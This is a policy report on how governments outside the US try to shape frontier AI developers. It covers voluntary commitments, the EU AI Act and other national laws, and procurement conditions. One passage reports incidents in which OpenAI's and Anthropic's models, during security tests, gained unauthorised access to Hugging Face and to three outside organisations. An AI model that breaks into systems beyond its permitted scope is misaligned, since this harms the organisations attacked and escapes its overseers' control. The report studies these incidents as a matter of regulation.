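Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without publishing safety documentation. It described the release as experimental and said that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short model card (a summary of a model's abilities, limits and test results) in mid-April and a fuller report at the end of that month.

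In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers put its models, including Gemini 2.5, through rigorous safety checks.

Whether Google broke its promise depends on when it had to report. The Seoul signers agreed to publish their models' capabilities and limitations, but the text sets no deadline for doing so, either before or after launch. Google could therefore plausibly deny a breach. Its reason for the delay, that the model was "experimental", was still a poor one, because members of the public who use an experimental model face the same risks as those who use a finished one.

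The dispute brought no penalty. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a report on severe risks at launch. The letter may have contributed to this, but EU transparency duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August and are at least as likely an explanation.

### Do companies treat their home government better?

The 2023 promises to the White House allow only a rough comparison, because most of the companies that signed were American. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers rated each company independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements, which affected about a quarter of the ratings.

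The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters, or weights, from theft, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

A zero means the team found no adequate public evidence. Public reporting was the only area in which the companies had promised to publish evidence, and a company with excellent security might sensibly keep quiet about it. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but only eight of the sixteen make models that produce either.

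The 53% can't be compared with the 18% median for the Seoul frameworks, because the two teams measured different things. The individual indicators are more informative. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens to understand AI.

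Companies that signed earlier also scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their high scores partly reflect what they were doing anyway.

The White House could regulate these companies, buy from them and restrict their exports, which the hosts of the Seoul summit mostly could not. Yet it did not get full compliance with a promise that nobody monitored. This suggests that vague wording and a lack of checks weaken a voluntary promise whichever government asks for it, but it can't show how much a government's power over the companies helps.

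### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In its Hiroshima Process code of conduct, the G7 asks developers to manage risks, report on their models and protect them from theft. In December 2024 Italy, then the group's chair, announced a reporting mechanism. CISAC's *Sommet de Paris 2025 pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a declaration by an international body for authors' societies and other rights holders, describes the mechanism as a way to verify how far participating companies comply.

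The mechanism is a questionnaire run by the OECD, which launched it in February 2025 and asked for the first answers by April. Companies describe their own practices and face no penalty for giving thin answers or not responding. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a large group of Japanese firms, but not Meta or xAI.

The OECD analysed those twenty reports in September 2025. It compared what the organisations said about testing, risk management and content labelling, and found that some had much more developed practices than others. Because the analysis relied on the companies' own answers, it can show which companies claim to use outside testers but not whether the testing was any good.

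The Hiroshima questionnaire still has some value because it standardised the questions companies answer. At the time of the French summit, the regulatory news service MLex reported complaints from speakers, including one from Cohere, that companies' responses to overlapping voluntary commitments were creating complexity and patchy results. Companies that answer the same questions are easier to compare, and a study group could reuse their answers with almost no extra work.

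The reports are at level 2. Much of their content was already in model cards and safety frameworks, so the largest developers probably disclosed only a modest amount of new information, and firms that had published little before probably disclosed more. Political interest also seems to have faded. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from their June summit did not mention it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

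### How the UK came to test American models

The UK has had more influence through its testers than through any written agreement. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to give the government's new AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) access to their models before release. But in April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Asked by Computer Weekly when it would push for mandatory commitments, the responsible ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

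Access improved later that year. The institute tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, in some cases together with its American counterpart. Testers typically use a model over a connection that the company controls, and the company keeps the weights. Some companies have given testers versions without the usual safeguards, so that they can see what the model would do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards.

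The tests have led companies to change their products. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had received more than a dozen reports from the institute about weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and had fixed some of them. Anthropic wrote that it had restructured part of its safeguards because of an attack that government testers found. Both companies have an interest in appearing cooperative, but they were admitting specific faults in their own products. Such fixes normally protect users everywhere, which is a level 4 change. Letting a foreign government's staff test a model before release is a level 5 change.

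Three things limit what a study group can conclude from this. The UK institute has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or order a repair, so a company that dislikes the arrangement can end it. The American institute took part in much of the work, so it is hard to credit the UK alone. Companies also had commercial reasons to find weaknesses in their safeguards and already hired outside testers.

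The UK probably gained access because it had useful expertise to offer. It had hired experienced researchers from the industry, and its testers could draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which a private testing firm would find hard to match. This resembles the expert route to influence described in the previous section, except that these experts took their findings straight to the company. A study group could copy the approach only if one of its members built and funded a team that developers wanted to work with.

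### The New Delhi commitments

India also obtained voluntary commitments from Indian and foreign frontier developers, which it announced at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The companies agreed to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also agreed to strengthen their testing of models across languages and cultural settings, but they face no penalty for failing to meet either commitment.

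Some signers had to do little to keep the promise on statistics. Anthropic had published such figures since early 2025 and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT use that September, both before the summit. The promise on languages is more interesting because India has an obvious reason to ask how well a model answers medical questions in Tamil, while an American government has little. If a developer starts to publish its error rates in Indian languages, India can reasonably claim some credit for a disclosure at level 2. Its claim would be stronger if Indian officials had asked for those languages and tests. No outside body appears to have scored these commitments yet.

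### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is the closest current test of what outside governments can obtain from AI companies. French president Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty participants. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as did ten companies, which the Turkish newspaper Sabah (2026) lists as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

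Only Cohere and Mistral signed alongside their home governments. The American government did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting, according to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were evidently willing to endorse a foreign text that Washington had not, at least when it was not binding.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. It is unclear why the two companies stayed away, since both had sent executives to lunch with G7 leaders in France that June. The UK and Japan took part in the November meeting but are not among the six governments on the published list of signers, though Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an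 endorser. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The fullest account of the promises is in a Paraguayan newspaper report, ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers of advanced models agreed to:

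- tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate them;
- set up ways to interrupt a system's operation;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

All the signers agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in one public repository, and to improve early warnings about serious incidents. Governments promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

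Libnanews notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that nothing in the text was objectionable but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. The record of the Seoul commitments partly supports his prediction, since companies published documents without a regulator but also loosened the commitments in them.

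Much of what developers promised in Paris repeats promises made in Seoul. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish reports on their models and admit outside testers, so they could keep those promises without changing what they do. A company that runs its models on its own servers can easily keep the promise to interrupt a system, but this is close to impossible for copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. It's therefore odd that Mistral accepted the promise without any obvious qualification.

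The public repository and the incident warnings would be a bigger change. The repository would put results in one format, so a bank or a ministry could compare models before choosing a supplier, and a study group whose members had no testing laboratory could use the same data. Early warnings would give governments information that companies have often released late or only in part. The repository and the warnings would both count as level 2 disclosure. Giving independent experts access to models that no outsider had tested before release would reach level 5.

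Four weeks after the signing, the Call is at level 1. Google and Meta, which promised France nothing, will be a useful comparison over the next year or so. If they start publishing evaluation results and incident reports much as OpenAI and Microsoft do, the more likely causes are law, customers or competition. If only the signers do so, it is more likely that the Call had an effect. Mistral may be the most informative case, because it signed a second promise before publishing the framework it owed under the first.

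## Can member states' laws reach a company based elsewhere?

A government can apply its laws to a foreign company, but it can enforce them only through something the company has or wants in the country, such as an office, a bank account or paying customers. Many governments have this kind of leverage over at least some frontier AI companies based elsewhere. They have mostly used it to change what a product does for their own residents, and hardly ever to change how a company trains or tests a model.

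### Applying a law and enforcing it

Countries can generally make rules about conduct abroad that affects people at home. South Korea's AI law, for example, applies to systems outside the country if they affect Korean users or markets, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Countries' power to enforce such rules abroad is much more limited. Korean inspectors can't search an office in San Francisco without American consent, and American courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties.

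Regulators may fine a foreign company but be unable to collect the money. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, about €90 million in total. Clearview replied that European law did not apply to it because it had no offices or customers in Europe, and it appears to have paid nothing. Most frontier AI companies can't take this position, because they sell subscriptions in Europe and want to keep doing so.

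Bradford's Brussels effect is separate from the legal reach of a state's laws. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf complains that people use the term loosely, both for foreign companies that obey EU law because it applies to them and for those that adopt EU standards for other reasons. If Halden AI, the invented Seattle company, obeys Brazilian law when it serves Brazilians, Brazil has enforced its law, but the rule has spread only if Halden also follows it in Canada.

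### What gives a regulator a hold?

**Local subsidiaries** have staff, contracts and money that a court can reach. A company can close its subsidiary, as the social network X did in Brazil in August 2024 during a dispute over orders to remove user accounts. A Supreme Court judge then ordered internet providers to block X because it had no legal representative in the country, and froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a sister company. X returned in October after it appointed a representative, paid its fines and removed the user accounts.

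A **required local representative** gives regulators someone to write to when a company has no local office. In South Korea, a foreign AI company without an address there must appoint one if it has total annual revenue above 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI revenue above 10 billion won or a million daily Korean users, according to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The rule affects OpenAI and Google, according to the Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Having a representative makes it harder for a company to ignore a regulator's letter, but the representative may have little money for a court to seize.

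**Fines on turnover** depend heavily on whether the law counts worldwide or local turnover. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If Halden earns $20 billion worldwide, including $1 billion in the EU, its maximum fine is $600 million, more than half its EU revenue. Brazil's data protection law limits the fine for each violation to 2% of revenue in Brazil or 50 million reais (roughly $9 million), whichever is lower. Halden could treat a fine of that size as a business expense.

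A government can block a service without the company's cooperation by ordering local internet providers to cut off access. Users can often get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides their location. Blocking also deprives the country's own residents of the service, and it does little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Regulators can use app stores to put pressure on companies with no local presence, because Apple and Google, which run the main stores, do business almost everywhere. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean stores after the privacy regulator raised concerns. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, revised its privacy policy and returned to the stores in April. Existing users could still use the app throughout, so the main pressure on DeepSeek was the loss of new customers.

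### How much binding law is there?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count. It examines the EU and nineteen countries or territories that, by its definition, host no frontier developer: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

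Five researchers searched laws, decrees, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it contained provisions on risks specific to such models. The researchers extracted every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded whom it addressed and its legal force. If a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded a confirmed absence. An AI model helped with most of the extraction, researchers checked each entry against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

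The team found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

Evaluation is the weakest area for anyone hoping to influence frontier developers. Of 136 provisions on testing or checking AI, six were in binding law, and only two of those, the EU's and South Korea's, reached the company that built the model. Ninety of the 136 provided for self-assessment. Eleven jurisdictions had set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found.

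Four BRICS members are in the sample, and none of them binds a model developer to evaluation:

- **Brazil** has binding provisions in criminal, court and election rules. A broader AI bill has been before the legislature since 2023.
- **India** has twenty provisions, but only one of the documents containing them is binding. It covers online intermediaries.
- **The UAE's** only binding provisions come from the data protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai.
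- **South Africa** has nothing that qualified. It withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

Schwab and colleagues assessed written law, and their sample of countries is not representative. Their framework also draws on EU law, which helps the EU score well. Some guidance is more binding in practice than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told the team that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the UAE that ignores its central bank's guidance risks its licence. But such guidance mostly influences companies that use AI, and may never affect the developer.

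Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted bills with binding duties for developers. If passed, the bills would still have to be enforced, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports concerns that countries that follow EU models may lack the capacity to enforce their laws.

### Is South Korea an exception?

South Korea is a partial exception. Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding evaluation requirement for model developers, but their detailed count includes Article 30 of the Korean law as one. The article's wording may explain the inconsistency. It legally requires companies that plan to offer AI for high-impact uses, such as health care, to make an effort to obtain certification first, but a company that tried and failed would not have broken the law.

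South Korea's law is stricter for the most powerful systems, whose operators must identify, assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that no other country had set formal safety requirements for such systems.

The Korean rules apply only to systems that were trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a measure of computation), employ state-of-the-art technology and pose a serious risk. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that very few models will ever meet these criteria. The EU presumes that a model is in its highest-risk class at a tenth of the Korean computation threshold.

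The penalties are also small. A company that breaks the rules on high-impact AI can be fined only if it then ignores a corrective order, and the maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT also promised a grace period of at least a year before any fines. OpenAI is unlikely to redesign a model to avoid a $20,000 fine. The reporting duties could still matter, because the ministry can use what it learns from risk assessments elsewhere. A draft notice described by Baker Botts would also require companies to report within seven days of a serious incident.

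### What must developers do under EU law?

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

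Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also notify the European Commission, test their models (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties affect training, testing and release, which is level 5 on the scale of influence.

Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the EU AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signers, and Microsoft signed too. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was on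 the first list of signers.

Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that companies that refuse to sign the code have the same duties under the Act as those that sign, and may show compliance in another way. The Seoul commitments differ greatly because they applied only to companies that signed them.

### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines, but so far it has mainly asked questions.

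The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese companies.

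In October the Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents earlier in the year. During security tests, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies.

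Any such investigation would test how far the Act reaches. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents, and some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read it more broadly, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. This seems sensible as policy, since a model can harm the people whose systems it attacks whether or not it is on sale. But it is a generous reading of a law about products on a market, and a court may not accept it.

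The Office is also small for this work. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. If the EU, with its large market and potentially very large fines, has so far obtained mainly disclosures, a smaller regulator would probably not get much further with a similar law.

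### Three regulators that acted without an AI law

Outside governments have changed AI products more quickly with older laws on privacy and online content. Schwab and colleagues mostly left out such laws because they aren't specific to general-purpose AI, so the 22% figure understates what a determined regulator can do.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, negotiated a list of changes and restored the service on 28 April. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which a Rome court reportedly annulled in March 2026, nearly three years after OpenAI agreed to the changes.

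Under EU privacy law, a company established in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator. OpenAI had no European subsidiary in early 2023, so Italy was free to act alone. OpenAI has since made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, and Ireland's regulator now takes the lead. A local subsidiary can therefore increase one regulator's power over a company while reducing another's.

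On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' public Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI. The penalty for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day (about $9,000 at the time). Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil two weeks later. The ANPD lifted its order on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object, and temporarily exclude posts from under-18s' accounts.

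A year of those fines would have cost Meta little more than $3 million, too little to explain why it complied. Meta has well over 100 million users in Brazil and launched its AI assistant there that October. It probably cared more about that launch and about avoiding a longer dispute with the regulator.

In early January 2026, users of X were asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. On 14 January, X announced new restrictions. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia conditionally lifted its own on 1 February. Journalists who tested Grok later in January could still obtain sexualised images of real people, so the restrictions worked only partly.

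The changes in the three cases applied to very different areas:

| Case | What changed | Where | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2023 | Users confirm their age | Italy | 3 |
| | A form for objecting to the use of personal data in training | Europe | 3 |
| | A setting that keeps new chats out of training | Worldwide | 4, if Italy prompted it |
| Brazil, 2024 | Notices and a simpler way to object | Brazil | 3 |
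| | No training on posts from under-18s' accounts | Brazil | 5, for Brazilian data only |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Grok's account on X refuses to edit real people into revealing clothing | Worldwide | 4, with several possible causes |
| | Grok on X refuses to generate images of real people in underwear | Where such images are illegal | 3 |

The changes confined to Italy and Brazil are the easiest to credit to a regulator, because the company made them only where the regulator had asked for them. The worldwide changes are harder to credit to any one regulator. OpenAI introduced its chat setting three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, but other regulators and business customers were also worried about privacy. By the time X restricted Grok, the UK's online safety regulator had opened an investigation and California's attorney general had announced another. Indonesia and Malaysia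 added to the pressure, but X might well have made the change without them.

Joint bodies played little part in the first response in all three cases. Europe's data protection authorities set up a task force on ChatGPT two weeks after Italy's order, after the Garante had published its conditions. Brazil acted alone, although Meta had paused the same training plan in the EU in June at the Irish regulator's request. Indonesia and Malaysia, both members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, each acted through their own authorities, and there is no sign that the association organised the blocks.

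### Does compliance stop at the border?

Compliance is divisible when a company can comply in one market without changing its product elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* predicted in 2022 that large American companies with high-risk AI systems were particularly likely to follow EU rules outside the EU as well. Researchers now disagree about whether that prediction holds for general-purpose models.

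Joel Christoph argued in an April 2026 essay, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, that AI compliance is much easier to divide by region than privacy compliance. To follow EU privacy law, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, and running a second, weaker system made no economic sense. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give its European customers extra risk assessments and disclosures, without repeating the expensive work of building the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may require changes to the model itself, but thinks the EU would have to specify those changes early.

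Marie Victoire Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, had argued the opposite in October 2025. The safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model rather than to a particular product built on it. In her view, companies that sign the Code would adopt these measures worldwide because customising a model for each market would be expensive.

They are partly talking about different things. Suppose Halden finds, during tests for the EU, that its model helps people make a pathogen. If it retrains the model, users in Nairobi get the safer version too. If it instead adds a filter that checks each request, it can switch the filter off outside Europe at almost no cost. X's restrictions on Grok show that a company can vary a system's behavior by location. The written test report is even easier to restrict, because Halden can send it only to Brussels.

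To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare the same model in different places, for example by sending identical dangerous requests from Berlin, São Paulo and Nairobi through both the public app and the API. Consistently weaker safeguards outside Europe would support Christoph. Iradukunda's argument requires identical safeguards, but finding them would not prove it, because the company might have adopted them to comply with American law or for its own reasons.

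The best evidence of cause would be an internal record, or a dated report to the AI Office, showing that a company changed a model or delayed its worldwide release because of an EU requirement. No such evidence is public yet, and the Office has had its powers for only four months. Comparing the Code's signers with Meta, which didn't sign, would help less because the Act binds Meta too. For now, Iradukunda's argument is more convincing for changes to the model itself, and Christoph's is more convincing for disclosures, filters and user settings.

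Governments can also copy one another's rules without help from companies. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, a 2025 article, finds that the EU AI Act's influence abroad is explained less well by the Brussels effect than by a process in which governments try different approaches and learn from one another. Such a process would give a study group a larger role.

### What could a study group add?

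Shared definitions would be a useful start. Schwab and colleagues found that fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI rely on written descriptions or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea also use a computing threshold, and their thresholds differ. A study group could recommend one definition for all members to adopt, so that a developer would know which of its models their rules covered. It could also draft a standard clause requiring large foreign developers to appoint a local representative, which would be easy to adopt and would help regulators with few staff.

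Incident reporting is another gap. Members could agree on who must report, what triggers a report, how soon it is due and what happens if a company fails to report. Only three of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined specified both a deadline and a penalty. They also found no body responsible for combining reports from different developers, so a failure that occurs in several models might go unnoticed. A study group could combine these reports without any power over companies, provided its members were willing to share what they received.

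A group could also pass evidence to a regulator with more power. Iradukunda suggests that countries keep databases of serious incidents, using the same categories of harm as the EU's Code, and share them with the AI Office. Kenya could then report a model's failure in Swahili to a body that can fine the developer. But the AI Office would decide which cases to pursue, which BRICS governments in particular may dislike.

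Joint investigations would save the most work. The British and Australian privacy regulators began investigating Clearview together in 2020 and then reached separate decisions under their own laws. Indonesia and Malaysia could have divided the testing of Grok between them and presented X with one set of findings. The investigators would have to be regulators, because a study group can't compel a company to hand over documents. Members would also need legal permission to exchange confidential information. The BRICS group would therefore need to bring in privacy and consumer authorities alongside the communications ministries.

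Perhaps the easiest demand for companies to meet would be for documents they already produce. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes developers choosing between compliance documents made only for Europe and documents that other regulators can also use. If Brazil, India and South Africa each required the safety report that a developer gives the EU's AI Office, with the same protection for confidential details, the developer would have almost no extra work and a weak excuse for refusing.

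## Can governments use their purchases as leverage?

Governments can use their purchases to get information from frontier AI companies and changes to the products their own officials use. Getting a company to change a model for everyone is much harder, partly because few governments spend enough on AI. The best precedent concerns Microsoft's document formats. Officials from many countries made a non-binding request for a worldwide change and eventually got it, though others were also pressing for it.

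### How a purchasing condition works

Suppose South Africa's health ministry wants an AI assistant for its clinics. Its tender requires bidders to disclose how often their model answers medical questions in Zulu incorrectly, and requires the winner to report serious failures within three days. Halden AI, the invented Seattle company, bids and attaches its test results. Officials, or a laboratory they hire, check the results and score the bids.

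If Halden wins, the conditions become terms of its contract, which can also let the ministry read the system's logs or send in an auditor. If Halden then hides a failure, the ministry can withhold payment, claim damages or end the contract.

The ministry can do all of this without an AI law or power over Halden's head office. Halden accepts the terms because it wants the sale and the ministry hasn't yet paid. South Africa has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, but it could put these conditions in its next tender.

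A contract covers only what the two sides agreed to, and only until it expires. Halden can also decide not to bid, in which case the ministry needs another supplier. If every good supplier refuses the same condition, the ministry will probably drop it.

### Japan's purchasing guideline

Japan has one of the most detailed sets of purchasing conditions for AI. Its Digital Agency (2026) revised its guideline on buying and using generative AI in June, and the new version took effect on 1 September. The guideline binds officials, who have to impose requirements on companies through tenders and contracts.

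*Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI* (Hamamoto, 2026) counts 33 requirements in the tender checklist, 20 of which ministries should normally include in every tender. For example, a bidder must be able to name the model and version it uses, and must design the system so the ministry can later switch suppliers. It also needs controls on harmful output and procedures for handling incidents. The checklist lists suggested evidence for each requirement, mostly documents that explain how the bidder tests its system.

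A second checklist recommends contract terms that stop the supplier from using a ministry's data for anything other than the service and that set out the supplier's duties after an incident. The supplier should limit the damage, find the cause, fix it and accept an audit if necessary. It should also provide, within reasonable limits, the information needed to explain the failure, which can include training data and algorithms.

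Suppose a Japanese ministry uses Halden's model to answer questions about benefits, and the model gives claimants wrong advice that costs them money. The ministry's chief AI officer must report this to the office of a government-wide advisory board, once when it happens and again after the response. The board collects such cases and can advise other ministries. Japan therefore has a central record of AI failures in government without a law that requires companies to report them. Halden must cooperate as its contract requires.

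The OECD records that all 25 national ministries had begun to use generative AI by September 2025. A survey described in MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* found no reported risk incidents up to then. The systems may have worked well, or officials, many of them new users, may not have recognised or reported failures.

The conditions have gaps. Officials can drop or relax requirements for low-risk projects. They can also buy a service on the company's standard terms, though normally only if they keep confidential information out of it. Under the guideline, officials who want their own conditions should negotiate a contract.

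A bigger difficulty is that ministries usually hire a contractor to build the system, and the contractor may build it on another company's model. The contract then binds only the contractor, which would have to get the same promises from the model's developer. A medium-sized software firm in Osaka is unlikely to persuade OpenAI to open its training data to auditors. Japan's security approval for cloud services has a similar gap. As Hamamoto points out, a platform needs approval, but the individual models on it do not.

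The guideline will therefore probably produce mostly disclosure, which is level 2 on the five-level scale of influence. No company has publicly said it changed a model because of the guideline, but three months is too short to expect that.

### Shared clauses and joint purchases

Governments could strengthen their position as buyers by asking for the same contract terms. The nearest example in AI is a set of contract clauses that the European Commission published for public buyers across the EU. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the clauses as non-binding templates, which a network of buyers updated in March 2025.

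The full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), covers systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The supplier must test the system before delivery and, if the buyer asks, again in the buyer's environment. Its documentation must let an outsider check compliance. The supplier must also keep logs, and if it has reason to think the system breaches the clauses, it must correct the fault immediately. Optional clauses can give buyers the logs in real time, or the source code and training data where they need these to explain a decision.

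There is also a lighter version for less risky systems, but IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that only the full version has detailed audit terms. A city buying a general office assistant would probably use the lighter one.

The data clauses assume that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data behind the system. A firm that builds on someone else's frontier model rarely has that access. Sanchez-Graells warned in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that much more work was needed to prevent botched purchases. The Commission describes the text as a working document and not its official position.

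Japan presented its procurement guideline to G7 ministers in May 2026 as a possible model for other countries, according to SamSearch's *Japan Sets New Standards for Secure AI Procurement at G7 Meeting* (2026). Its Digital Agency has published an English translation with editable checklists. A study group could turn these into a common set of clauses with fairly little work.

Joint purchasing would give governments more leverage, because a company that refused their conditions would lose several customers at once. The Pan American Health Organization already buys vaccines for about forty countries and territories through a common fund, and its contracts have long required suppliers to give it their lowest price. Manufacturers agreed because they wanted the large orders, although they later won exceptions for some newer vaccines.

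No group of governments appears to have bought access to a frontier model in this way. The BRICS Policy Center brief of May 2026 proposes common guidelines for assessing and certifying AI, and technical rules that all members would recognise, but not joint purchasing. Members would find it harder to pool purchases of AI than of vaccines. A measles vaccine does the same job in Brasília and Addis Ababa, whereas ministries want AI systems that fit their own languages, laws and computer systems. China would also be unlikely to join a purchase of American models.

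### The document-format case

In the early 2000s, most governments wrote their documents in Microsoft Office. Other companies' software could not always open the files properly, which made it hard for ministries to switch suppliers. Microsoft was moving to new formats based on XML, a public standard for structuring text, while Sun Microsystems and others were developing a rival format, OpenDocument.

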